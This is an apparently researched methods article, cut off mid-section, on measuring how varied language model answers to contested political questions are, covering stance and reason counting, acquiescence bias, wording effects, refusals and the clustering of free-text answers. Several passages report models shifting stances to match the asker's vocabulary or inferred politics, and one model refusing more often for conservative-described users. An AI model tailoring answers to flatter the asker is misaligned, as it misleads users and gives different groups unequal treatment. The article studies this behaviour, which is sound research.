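# Measuring the range of viewpoints in language model answers to contested questions

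## What is being counted

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that have learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. People ask chatbots about matters on which informed people disagree, such as immigration, taxation or how to vote. Researchers who study viewpoint diversity want to know how many distinct positions appear in the answers, how evenly the answers divide among them, and whether different models agree more than they should. They usually ask several models the same question many times, sort the answers by what they assert, and compute a score from the sizes of the groups. Much of the arithmetic comes from ecology, with viewpoints in place of species.

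The range of viewpoints in model answers matters because a few models answer a great many people. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, a survey from February 2026, found that 44% of US adults said they had ever used ChatGPT and 24% said they had used Gemini, while no other chatbot passed 17%. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported from a later Pew survey that 8% of US adults were using chatbots to get information about the election. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a press account of the same survey, 76% of these users sought candidates' positions on issues and 40% sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. (Only 427 respondents were in this group, so the margin of error is nearly six points.)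 McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots have also recommended candidates outright.

A model that gives everyone the same conclusion for the same reason reaches all its users, while a newspaper columnist who always argues the same way reaches only the readers of one column. If other models give that conclusion too, users who switch to a competitor get the same answer. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, describe the long-run fear as "knowledge collapse", in which people come to depend on an intermediary that passes on a shrinking part of what humanity knows and thinks. People do not yet depend on chatbots to that extent. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people worldwide used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier,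 and only 1% called AI their main source of news.

### Stances and viewpoints

A contested question is one that informed people disagree on and that no agreed evidence settles. Whether a country should make voting compulsory is a good example, because two people can accept every figure on turnout and still disagree. Whether compulsory voting raises turnout is a poor one, since election records go a long way towards answering it. Researchers put a contested question to a model as a proposition, a single statement for the model to judge or write about, such as "Voting in national elections should be compulsory." Here are four invented answers to that proposition.

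| Answer | Stance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes. If everyone votes, parties can no longer ignore the poor and the young." | For | Equal representation |
| "Yes. Citizens owe each other this much, as they owe each other jury service." | For | Civic duty |
| "No. The right to vote includes the right to stay at home." | Against | Personal liberty |
| "That depends on the country. Where trust in the state is low, a fine may do more harm than good; elsewhere it may help." | Neutral | Effects differ by place |

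The stance of an answer is for, against, neutral or declined, where "declined" means that the model would not answer. A viewpoint is a stance and the main reason the answer gives for it. The table therefore contains three stances and four viewpoints. A yes-or-no tally would record the first two answers only as agreement, even though they give different reasons. If compulsory voting did not change government policy, the argument from representation would be much weaker, but the argument from duty would be unaffected.

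Answers that make the same point count as one viewpoint, however they are worded. "Make everybody vote and politicians will have to court people on low incomes" belongs with the first answer, although the two sentences share few words. A viewpoint is a property of the text, so the term does not imply that a model believes anything. A bare count would give a viewpoint that appears in one of a thousand answers the same weight as one that appears in half of them, so researchers often report an effective number of viewpoints instead. This is the number of equally common viewpoints that would give the same diversity score.

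Wright and colleagues count claims about the world rather than viewpoints, and define "epistemic diversity" as the diversity of such claims in a set of outputs. The two counts can give different results. An essay for compulsory voting and an essay against it may both mention that Australia fines people who fail to vote, which a count of claims would record as an overlap. Two essays that defend compulsory voting for the same reason may cite entirely different facts.

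### Where the variety comes from

Suppose a researcher gathers several hundred answers to the voting proposition from a dozen models. The whole collection, called a response pool, contains arguments on both sides. Each answer might present both sides, each model might say yes on one run and no on the next, or some models might always say yes while others always say no. These possibilities are easy to confuse, and a study of medical advice shows how much they can differ.

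Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, assembled 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. They presented every case ten times to each of twelve models and once to each of 25 physicians. Within a single answer, the models usually mentioned the values that favoured each option before choosing one. The average coverage score was 0.86, where 1 would mean that every answer mentioned every relevant value on both sides. This breadth within an answer is usually called Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as respectable.

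The range of views within a single answer is hard to score, because a reader who holds one view may prefer an answer that simply states it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) encountered this problem with a benchmark in which a judge model estimates whether a particular user would feel that the whole answer represents their view. The paper explains that answers that take one side often score higher on this benchmark than answers that present several.

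Within-model diversity is the spread of one model's answers over repeated runs. The medical result looks quite different on this measure. For 11 of the 12 models, all ten runs gave the same recommendation in at least half of the cases. The runs used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves a good deal of chance in the choice of each next word, so the answers could have varied. To check whether the instruction to pick an option had produced the consistency, Chandak and colleagues removed it. About 99% of responses still recommended one option, and the models stayed just as consistent. A patient who reads such an answer learns that there are two sides, but gets the same advice as other patients with the same case.

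Rewording a question is different from repeating it, and can change answers that look firm. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models about each topic in three wordings and took each model's majority answer as its stance. On one topic, seven models' stance was "no" and two models' was "yes", but five of the nine gave the opposite of their majority answer to at least one wording. With a single wording, the researchers could have mistaken that instability for a difference between models. Answers may also depend on who asks. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, reported on researchers studying the answers that voters receive.

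Between-model diversity, the part of the spread that comes from differences between models, can be large. *MillStone* (2025), a test of models on controversial issues, lists twelve issues on which the two most distant models were more than 80 percentage points apart. On whether to keep the US penny, Llama 3.1 8B took one side in 100% of runs and Claude Opus 4 took that side in 1.1%. These are the widest gaps in the study, so they are not typical. Some may reflect reticence more than opposition, since on nineteen issues Claude Opus 4 took neither side in more than 30% of its answers.

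Pooled diversity is the spread of answers across all the models. In the medical study, the models looked varied as a group. Chandak and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much weight each model and each physician gave to the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm, and justice. The average distance between two models' weightings was 0.100, compared with 0.114 between two physicians' weightings, a difference well within sampling error. A sample of only twelve models and 25 physicians can't prove that the two groups are equally diverse, but the result makes it hard to argue that these models form a monoculture on this measure. Chandak and colleagues point out, however, that a patient consults one model, not the group.

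Terminology differs between papers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) borrows three terms from ecology, using alpha for within-model diversity, beta for between-model diversity and gamma for pooled diversity. It re-examines *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which uses "intra-model repetition" when one model keeps giving similar answers and "inter-model homogeneity" when different models give similar answers. *More Is Not More* (2026), on simulated opinions, uses alpha for the spread within one experimental condition and beta for the difference between two conditions, so its beta scores need not compare models.

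### The same pool from different models

A reader cannot tell from a pooled figure which of these situations produced it. For example, suppose two hypothetical pairs of models can answer only "for" or "against" on the voting proposition. In the split pair, one model always answers "for" and the other always "against". In the mixed pair, each model answers "for" on half its runs and "against" on the other half. If a researcher draws equally from both models in a pair, the pool is half "for" and half "against" for either pair.

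A simple measure of spread distinguishes the pairs. If a share *p* of the answers is "for", the chance that two answers drawn at random differ is 2*p*(1 − *p*). The researcher computes this chance for the pool and for each model, then subtracts the average of the two models' values from the pooled value to get the between-model part of the spread.

| | Split pair | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Share "for" in each model | 100% and 0% | 50% and 50% |
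| Share "for" in the pool | 50% | 50% |
| Pooled diversity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average within-model diversity | 0 | 0.5 |
| Between-model part | 0.5 | 0 |

Most real cases should fall in the middle. If one model answers "for" 80% of the time and the other does so 20% of the time, the pooled answers are again evenly split, with a diversity of 0.5. Of that, 0.32 is within the models and 0.18 is between them.

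The two pairs are very different for the person asking. Someone who uses one model from the split pair gets the same answer every time and has to consult the other model to hear the opposing case. Someone who uses either model from the mixed pair has an even chance of getting each answer when asking once, and a 75% chance of seeing both when asking three times. The models' popularity also affects what people hear. In Pew's February table, ChatGPT had 44 users for every 6 of Claude's. If the split pair's users divided in that ratio, with nobody using both, 88% of them would hear only the more popular model's answer, while the researcher's pool, drawn evenly from both models, would still be half and half.

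Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, similarly warn that a model can match people's overall answers while misrepresenting the groups they belong to. In their hypothetical example, two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model that imitates the groups swaps the two probabilities. The overall probability is still correct at 0.5, but the prediction for each group is off by 0.6.

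### Lean and spread

Much of the public argument about politics in chatbots is about lean, the average position of the answers on some scale such as left to right. Diversity is how widely the answers scatter around that average. On a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), five answers at −9, −7, −3, 0 and +4 average −3, so this pool leans left but is also quite varied. Five answers at 0 have no lean and no variety. If every model replied to the voting proposition that much depends on the country, nobody could accuse the pool of bias, but readers wouldn't learn from it why people support or oppose the law.

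*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) draws the same contrast, treating answers as points in a space where each side of an issue has its own region. A "neutral" model stays at the centre, outside both regions, whereas a pluralistic model can produce answers in both. Lean and spread can also change together, though a shift in lean does not by itself imply a change in spread. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models gave more left-leaning and libertarian answers than smaller ones of the same family, and that their answers mostly varied less across languages.

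*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a study set in Switzerland, found that models from five countries converged on the same abstract political position, whether or not their developers had released them openly. It concluded that "market diversity does not produce political diversity". As the title indicates, though, the politics measured depended on the instrument, and agreement on abstract principles may not extend to concrete proposals. The wide gaps in *MillStone* also give reason to be cautious about generalising from one set of questions to another. A political scale also misses differences in the reasons given, so the two "for" answers about compulsory voting would sit at the same point on it.

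### Narrow compared with what

Homogenisation is a narrower spread of answers than one would expect from a stated comparison. Claims about it often rest on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate program computes to represent a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) asked each of several models 1,000 times to describe an application of language models, turned every response into 1,536 numbers, and treated two responses as equivalent if their lists were closer together than a chosen threshold. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction and near 0 when they are largely unrelated. This method can compare millions of pairs of answers, more than anyone has time to read. However, it picks up topic and phrasing as well as meaning, so answers for and against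 compulsory voting can be close together.

With this method, Jiang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.821 between answers to the same prompt, across 42 models, and 0.781 between answers to different paraphrases of a prompt. Any two sensible answers to one question have something in common, so although these numbers look high, they are not enough to determine how much similarity is too much. Schaeffer and colleagues make this their central objection: "Homogeneity is a comparative property".

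The same results can be accurately reported as rising diversity or as homogenisation, depending on what they are compared with. Wright and colleagues criticise earlier findings of low diversity for covering a single point in time and lacking a baseline. They tested 27 models on 155 topics and found that newer models generally made more diverse claims than their predecessors of the past three years, but that every model was less diverse than the top pages of a Google search on the same topics.

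Other possible comparisons include the views that people hold and a null model, which is a statistical description of how much agreement to expect if the models answered independently. None of them makes the widest possible spread the ideal. Wu and Bodhwani note that a set of answers can be diverse because it includes positions that nobody in the relevant population supports, and that a concentrated set can be appropriate where people largely agree. Opinion on a contested question need not split evenly. If four in five informed people opposed compulsory voting, a pool of answers with four in five "against" would match the balance of their views.

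## Choosing propositions and collecting answers

The way a researcher collects a response pool affects how varied it looks. The method can hide real differences. If a model may answer only "agree" or "disagree", for instance, the pool can contain at most two stances and no reasons. The method can also add differences unrelated to viewpoint, such as when a model changes its answer because the options appear in a new order.

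### Which propositions

Many researchers take their propositions from voting advice applications, online questionnaires that compare a voter's answers with the positions of political parties. These propositions suit the purpose because parties take different sides on them. For *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) collected 239 such statements from seven European countries. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a study of the Swedish election of September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) took 97 statements from three popular Swedish applications and added ten of their own.

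The Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, is very common in research on models but less suitable. One item is that governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public, and another is that astrology accurately explains many things. Neither is contested, so identical answers from every model would reveal little about the range of views. A list of only the most bitter disputes would be skewed the other way, towards disagreement. Settling the list before collecting answers is safer, because dropping the unanimous items afterwards changes how alike the models look.

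*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries instead of survey items. The posts are closer to real political talk, but they are often ambiguous. Two annotators read the 90 answers from 30 cases in which different ways of asking about a post had produced conflicting stances. Ten answers addressed a side issue, and seven judged a person, group or country instead of the proposal. A good proposition makes one claim, because answers about different things do not really disagree, and counting their stances would overstate the diversity in these cases.

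### A habit of agreeing

Survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. If a language model does the same, its agreement is easy to mistake for a stance. Researchers can detect this by presenting the model with both a proposition and its negation and checking whether it agrees with both.

| "Voting should be compulsory" | "Voting should not be compulsory" | Likely reading |
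|---|---|---|
| Agree | Disagree | For compulsory voting |
| Disagree | Agree | Against compulsory voting |
| Agree | Agree | Habit of agreeing |
| Disagree | Disagree | Habit of disagreeing |

Suppose a model agrees with the proposition in 90% of runs and with its negation in 70%. Judged by the proposition alone, support for compulsory voting is 90%. But disagreement with the negation also counts as support, and that rate is only 30%. The average, 60%, is a better estimate if the habit of agreeing inflates both rates of agreement equally.

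Averaging the answers to a proposition and its negation does not help when measuring diversity. If a dozen models agree with everything, they look unanimous on the original proposition. If the researcher adds the negation and converts every answer into a stance on the original, the same models look evenly split, because half of their answers count as "for" and half as "against". Both results are spurious, so the researcher has to keep each model's two answers together as a pair and report contradictory pairs separately.

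Even people normally contradict themselves to some extent. Ceron and colleagues gave six students 50 statements and their negations, and measured agreement between the two sets of answers on a scale where 0 means chance and −1 means that every answer flips when the statement is negated. The students scored −0.69, while the best model of the time scored −0.36.

Models can also be biased towards "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, took questions about legal texts that offered two options, such as "valid" or "void", and rephrased them as yes-or-no questions. In English, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203% in the five models. Four of the five also favoured "no" when the question began "Do you disagree", where "no" signals agreement. These models are no longer current, but *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability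 Operators* (2026) found strong biases in newer ones too, some towards "yes" and some towards "no".

A habit of agreeing can look left-wing or right-wing, depending on the questionnaire. In the European statements that Ceron and colleagues used, left and centre parties tended to agree and right-wing parties to disagree, so a model that agreed with everything would resemble the left and centre. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, coded the Political Compass items by hand and found 36 on which agreement is right-wing and 20 on which it is left-wing. On their scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), a respondent who mildly agreed with all 62 items would score (36 − 20)/62, or about +0.26. The six models they tested scored between −1.23 and −0.42, so a habit of agreeing cannot explain their left-wing lean.

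### Multiple choice or free text

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but they leave out the model's reasons. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), for example, asked models ten survey questions, including how important God is in their life on a scale from 1 to 10, and told them to reply with only the score or option.

The format can also change the stance. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about contentious topics in both multiple-choice and free-text formats. For the seven open-weight models, the two answers fell on the same side in 70.6% of matched cases. Osman and colleagues found less agreement when they tested one model, Gemma 3 12B, on 2,000 posts. They gave it five multiple-choice prompts and also had it write a reply to the politician and a comment quoting the post. The model took the same stance on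 at least four of the five multiple-choice prompts for 1,460 posts. The reply and the comment both matched that stance on only 714 of these (48.9%).

Some of this disagreement may come from scoring. Free text needs a judge, usually another model, to decide which stance an answer takes. When Osman and colleagues checked their judge by hand, it had classified 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments correctly. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured how often a change of vocabulary made the seven downloadable models switch sides in free text, and the rate ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge model. Sorting answers by the reasons they give is even harder and needs separate methods.

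Even so, a study of viewpoints almost has to collect free text. Free text is also closer to how people use chatbots, since voters ask for help with a task more often than for the model's opinion. Bruinsma and colleagues therefore gave models 77 writing tasks, including speeches, letters and social media captions. A smaller multiple-choice sample on the same propositions is still useful for checking the judge.

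### Wordings and runs

Rewording a prompt usually reveals more variation than repeating it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that two answers to a factual question were more likely to differ in correctness if they came from different wordings than from repeated runs of one wording. The same can be true of political questions. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated 500 survey questions four times at a temperature of 1.0, and in most cases a model picked the same option every time. Repetition alone can therefore miss reversals like those that rewording produced in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*.

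How much variation comes from the prompt and how much from repeated sampling depends on what the researcher measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributed 36% of the variation in originality to the prompt and 11% to repeated sampling. For the quantity of output, the prompt accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. Researchers have no good grounds for assuming in advance that either source is negligible for viewpoints.

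Lowering the temperature to zero does not remove all variation in a model's answers. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, repeated runs at that setting still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. More importantly, a model that gives two options nearly equal probability will consistently pick the slightly more likely one, but a small change of wording may switch its answer. The model therefore looks stable when a question is repeated and erratic when it is paraphrased, although its underlying uncertainty is the same.

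If a model's answers split evenly between two stances, ten runs leave a margin of error of about 31 percentage points and thirty runs leave about 18. Ceron and colleagues used thirty runs and accepted a stance as reliable only if the 95% confidence interval excluded both 45% and 55%, which required about 22 of the 30 answers to fall on one side. They used a statement to estimate the model's politics only if it also passed tests of paraphrase, negation and option order.

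A study of lean can reasonably use this filter, but a study of diversity can't, because it removes the statements on which a model gives different answers. Osman and colleagues also discarded inconsistent cases. Few neutral answers were left, so nearly all the remaining stances were for or against. A reader who saw only those cases would think the models were more decided than they were.

### Answers that follow the format

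In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) averaged over variations in the prompt instead of discarding unstable answers. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families under 300 prompt configurations, each a different combination of features such as language, introductory text, instructions, answer symbols and option order. Testing every combination was impractical, so they drew a sample in which each language, each option order and so on appeared about equally often. In the main experiment, they computed an average position from the model's probabilities for the four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", instead of collecting written answers.

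The details of the prompt affected the scores. Changing only the prompt's language often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on axes that run from −10 to +10. With the options in their standard order, a model that always chose the first one, regardless of the proposition, would score about +4.36 on the social axis, well into the authoritarian range.

Reversing the options and averaging the scores cancels this effect. Suppose "strongly disagree" scores −2 and "strongly agree" scores +2. A model that always picks the first option scores −2 in one order and +2 in the other, so its average is zero. This happens on every proposition, which places the model at the centre of the map, as random guessing also would. Reversal does not correct for a habit of agreeing, because a model with that habit picks "agree" wherever it appears in the list. Only negated or balanced propositions correct for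 that habit.

A position at the centre may therefore mean that the model holds moderate views, or that the content of the propositions had no consistent effect on its answers. Debevc and colleagues looked at individual answers to tell these apart. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, chose a "strongly" option on nearly four in five propositions. Yet its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, the usual lean of larger models, exactly half the time, as they would by chance. When Gemma 3 27B was told to answer as a centrist, it chose "strongly" on only about a quarter of propositions and still leaned in a consistent direction. Both models might sit fairly near the centre, but only the larger one gave anything like moderate answers.

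The smallest model's answers would also mislead a study of diversity, because they change with the order of the options. A tally would show a lot of within-model diversity, but none of it would reflect reasons for or against a proposition.

### Neutral answers and refusals

Bruinsma and colleagues had a related problem with neutral answers. They combined their 107 propositions with the 77 writing tasks and gave each combination to six models once, at a temperature of zero. Another model sorted every response into one of six categories: only for, mostly for, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, and refusal. The researchers had planned a check by human coders but had not completed it. They said a model had a "clear tendency" on a proposition if at least half of its responses fell into one category. The results below are for prompts that did not tell the model which side to take.

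| Model | Propositions with a majority category | Majority neutral or ambivalent | Majority for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 84 | 77 | 7 |
| Gemini | 70 | 43 | 27 |
| Grok | 59 | 9 | 50 |
| Mistral | 53 | 22 | 31 |
| Claude | 52 | 31 | 21 |
| DeepSeek | 49 | 11 | 38 |

GPT was the most consistent model by this measure and also the least opinionated, with texts that favoured one side on just seven propositions. A model counts as consistent if the same category keeps recurring across writing tasks, so one that always writes "there are arguments on both sides" is as consistent as one that always argues for the proposition. DeepSeek had a majority category on the fewest propositions, but the second-highest number of majorities in favour of the proposition.

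No model had a majority against any proposition. Bruinsma and colleagues caution that this may come from the wording and selection of the propositions. The tasks may also have contributed. The paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which will probably elicit an argument for the euro.

The neutral category combines texts that set out both sides, texts that merely describe the issue, and texts whose position is unclear. An essay with three good arguments on each side gets the same code as an evasive paragraph, though it is far more useful to a reader. A study of viewpoints should at least separate balanced answers from empty ones.

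Averages have the opposite fault and can make a divided set of answers look mild. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, 12 of Grok's responses were for, 25 were neutral, 37 were against and three were refusals. With the five stances scored from +2 to −2, the average was −0.46. That looks like mild opposition, but 31 of the 77 texts presented only one side. The answers vary across writing tasks, and each prompt was run only once, so we can't tell how much of that variation would also appear if Grok wrote the same speech twice.

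Instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, can make neutral answers more common. Osman and colleagues compared three models before and after this stage. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% in Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% in Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen. Gemma's agreement across prompts fell from 60.8% to 49.5%, but it barely changed when the researchers left out neutral and "not sure" answers. The tuned model seemed less consistent mainly because it switched between neutral and other answers.

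The researcher also needs a rule for counting refusals. Suppose a model answers "for" in 40% of runs, "against" in 10%, and declines in the other half. If the researcher drops the refusals, the remaining answers split 80 to 20, and the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ is 0.32. If refusals count as a category, the chance rises to 0.58. The lower figure measures variety among the answers that state an opinion, and the higher figure measures variety among all the responses users receive. A report should give both figures and the refusal rate.

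Dropping refusals is riskier when they are more common for some kinds of prompts than others. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues described an imaginary user to each model before asking a question, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of these prompts even after retries. It failed to answer more often when the description suggested a conservative. Some missing answers are technical failures rather than refusals. Bruinsma and colleagues received 1,952 blank responses, 1,720 of them from DeepSeek, and almost all of DeepSeek's had hit the length limit. They treated all the blank responses as missing data, since a blank gives no evidence that a model declined to take a position.

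### Answers that follow the user

Paraphrases should keep the meaning fixed, but people on different sides of an issue often use different words for it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested whether models follow these cues, a tendency they call ideological mimicry. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Other questions contained a political premise, for example that immigration puts pressure on public services or helps the economy grow. The tests covered ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

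Answers moved towards the side the wording suggested. The gap between opposing versions, averaged over the ten models and both answer formats, was 0.74 points on a five-point scale for contested terms and 1.14 points for premises. Changing the terms alone reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven downloadable models and 4.2% for the three closed ones.

The larger figure for premises partly measures a model's willingness to go along with a loaded statement. In the multiple-choice version, the opposing premises were separate statements, and a model could reasonably accept both. Immigration might strain hospitals and also raise growth, for example. The contested terms are a cleaner test, though "illegal" makes a claim that "undocumented" does not.

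Statements about the user had stronger effects. When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as a conservative Republican, the share of survey questions on which a model's answer was closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat changed this share much less. The models may already have been answering as if to such a person. When asked which option the unidentified asker wanted to hear, they picked the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. If several models answer as if to the same kind of asker, they may agree more under a bare survey prompt than in ordinary use.

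Whether this variation counts as diversity depends on whose experience the measure is meant to describe. A model might oppose a migration policy whenever the user writes "illegal immigrants" and support it whenever the user writes "undocumented migrants". If half of users prefer each term, the pool of answers is evenly split, but each user keeps getting the same answer, as with the split pair of models. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that such a system only appears pluralistic, because its answers vary across the population but not within any one conversation.

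A model that can argue either case is more useful to a curious reader than one that can argue only one, and someone who rewrites the question in an opponent's vocabulary may get an opposing answer. But few people will think of doing this, and those who most need to hear the other side are probably the least likely to try. The real effect is also much weaker than in the imagined case, since most pairs of terms in the mimicry study produced no reversal. It is best to measure the variation caused by a question's wording and report it separately from the diversity that a single user can expect.

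### Separating wording, repetition and model

A researcher can separate the sources of variation only if every model answers the same propositions in the same wordings, several times each. A study might use 40 contested propositions and their negations, five neutral wordings of each statement, ten models and ten runs, for a total of 40 × 2 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 40,000 answers. Each answer would state a position and its main reason in free text, and each run would start a new conversation so that earlier answers could not influence it.

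The calculation extends the previous section's measure of spread, the chance that two answers differ. Here are invented shares of "for" answers from two models on one proposition.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Model B | 30% | 10% | 20% |

Within a single model and wording, the chance that two answers differ is 0.18, 0.50, 0.42 and 0.18 in the four cells. The average, 0.32, is the part due to repetition. With the wordings mixed but the models kept separate, the chance is 0.42 for model A and 0.32 for model B. These average 0.37, so wording adds 0.05. In the full pool, 45% of answers are "for" and the chance is 0.495, so differences between the models add the remaining 0.125.

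The split between variation due to repetition and variation due to wording depends on the number of runs per wording. With one run, the calculated repetition part is always zero, and the wording part includes all the chance variation. With two runs, a calculation from the observed shares still misses half of the repetition part on average. Comparing only pairs of separate runs, never an answer with itself, removes this error.

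All wordings of a proposition must have the same meaning. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to share the same task, content, answer format and scoring method. By that standard, a wording that negates the proposition, uses a contested term or describes the user is not a paraphrase. The researcher should separately compare answers to each proposition and its negation, to detect a tendency to agree with any statement, and collect answers to loaded wordings as an additional set. The same paper points out that averaging over more items, wordings and runs reduces the error they introduce, but the effects of temperature and scoring method remain however many answers the researcher collects. Repeating a small part of the study at another temperature, and with another judge, would show how much these choices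 change the results.

If the budget is tight, I would not cut the wordings first.

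## Grouping free-text answers into viewpoints

The design just described yields 40,000 free-text answers, which the researcher must sort into groups before counting viewpoints. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, list three ways to assign items to categories: use labels that came with the data, run a clustering algorithm, or treat every item as its own category. Answers to contested questions come without labels. If every answer were its own category, a model could get the maximum score by rewording the same point. The researcher therefore has to build the groups, and the rule used to build them strongly affects the number of groups.

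### From essays to groups of claims

Wright and colleagues published a detailed procedure for doing this on a large scale. They group claims, but grouping viewpoints raises most of the same problems.

They began with 1,000 human-written prompt templates, such as "write me an essay about" followed by a topic. Three of the researchers picked out 479 that ask for information, leaving out requests for creative writing, outlines and lists of references. They drew 200 of these at random and used them all for every topic, which gave 1.7 million answers.

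Next, the researchers had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, split each answer into claims, three sentences at a time. For example, "Compulsory voting raises turnout, and it exists in Australia and Belgium" contains three claims. They compared three versions of the instruction. The version they chose missed more claims than the simplest one (0.25 per passage, against 0.06), but the claims it produced were slightly more faithful to the text (4.69 on a five-point scale, against 4.58). The 1.7 million answers yielded 70 million claims, or about 41 per answer.

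The researchers then grouped claims that entail each other. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Australia fines people who fail to vote" and "People who don't vote in Australia face a fine" entail each other, so they belong in the same group. "Australia fines non-voters 20 dollars" entails both, but neither entails it, because they don't include the amount. Under this strict rule, it stays in a separate group.

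A small language model trained to recognise entailment made these judgements. Checking every pair of claims would have taken too long, so the program compared each claim only with the six earlier claims whose embeddings were most similar. In a trial with ten candidates per claim, 98.4% of the matches were among the first six. If a claim matched any of the six, it joined the group of its best match. Otherwise it started a new group. Even with this shortcut, the study needed about 744 million entailment checks. Wright and colleagues estimated that using GPT-5 for these checks would have cost about $44,640.

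A claim has to match only one member of a group to join it, and judgements of equivalence are imperfect, so a group can drift as it grows. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a study of essays by people and models on public debates, measured this problem with a different judge model. When that model called arguments A and B equivalent, and also B and C, it called A and C equivalent only 67.3% of the time. Wright and colleagues dealt with drift by running a second algorithm, DBSCAN, on every group of more than 100 claims. DBSCAN joins items that have enough neighbours within a fixed distance, so it splits a large group wherever there is a gap between dense clumps.

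### What grouping errors do to a count

To check the groups, two people rated 100 of them for cohesion and decided whether 360 ungrouped claims belonged in a nearby group, and a third person settled disagreements. The researchers then revised the prompts for a judge model until its ratings matched the human ones reasonably well, and used it to assess 15,000 samples. The average cohesion score was 4.17 out of 5, where 4 means that most claims in a group share at least one piece of information and 5 means that all of them do. The judge model classified 13.79% of the ungrouped claims it checked as belonging in the group they were compared with.

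Wrongly leaving a claim on its own raises the number of groups, while wrongly combining unrelated claims lowers it. Suppose 100 claims really form five groups of 20. The effective numbers below use Wright and colleagues' formula.

| Grouping | Number of groups | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 5.0 |
| Two claims from each group left on their own | 15 | 7.4 |
| Two groups merged | 4 | 3.8 |
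| Both errors | 14 | 5.8 |

If a tenth of the claims are each left in a group of their own, the raw count of groups triples, but the effective number rises by only about half because it gives less weight to rare groups. With both errors, the effective number is fairly close to the true value even though the groups are wrong, so a plausible total is poor evidence that the grouping worked.

Reducing one error usually increases the other. Wright and colleagues also grouped their claims with DBSCAN on embeddings alone, without checking entailment. The share of ungrouped claims that belonged elsewhere fell to 0.4%, but cohesion fell to 3.48. (They did not tune this version thoroughly, so it could probably do better.)

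Grouping errors are more dangerous when they affect some models more than others, because an error that affects all models equally may leave their ranking unchanged. If the entailment check misses more matches in elaborate prose than in plain sentences, a wordy model will look more diverse than it is. Researchers can't rule this out from an average score for the whole study, so they should check the groups separately for each model.

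### Letting an algorithm find the groups

Many studies skip the entailment step and cluster embeddings of whole answers. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with three methods on twelve topics, using 750 model answers per topic. All three methods determine the number of groups automatically, but they depend on settings that the researcher chooses.

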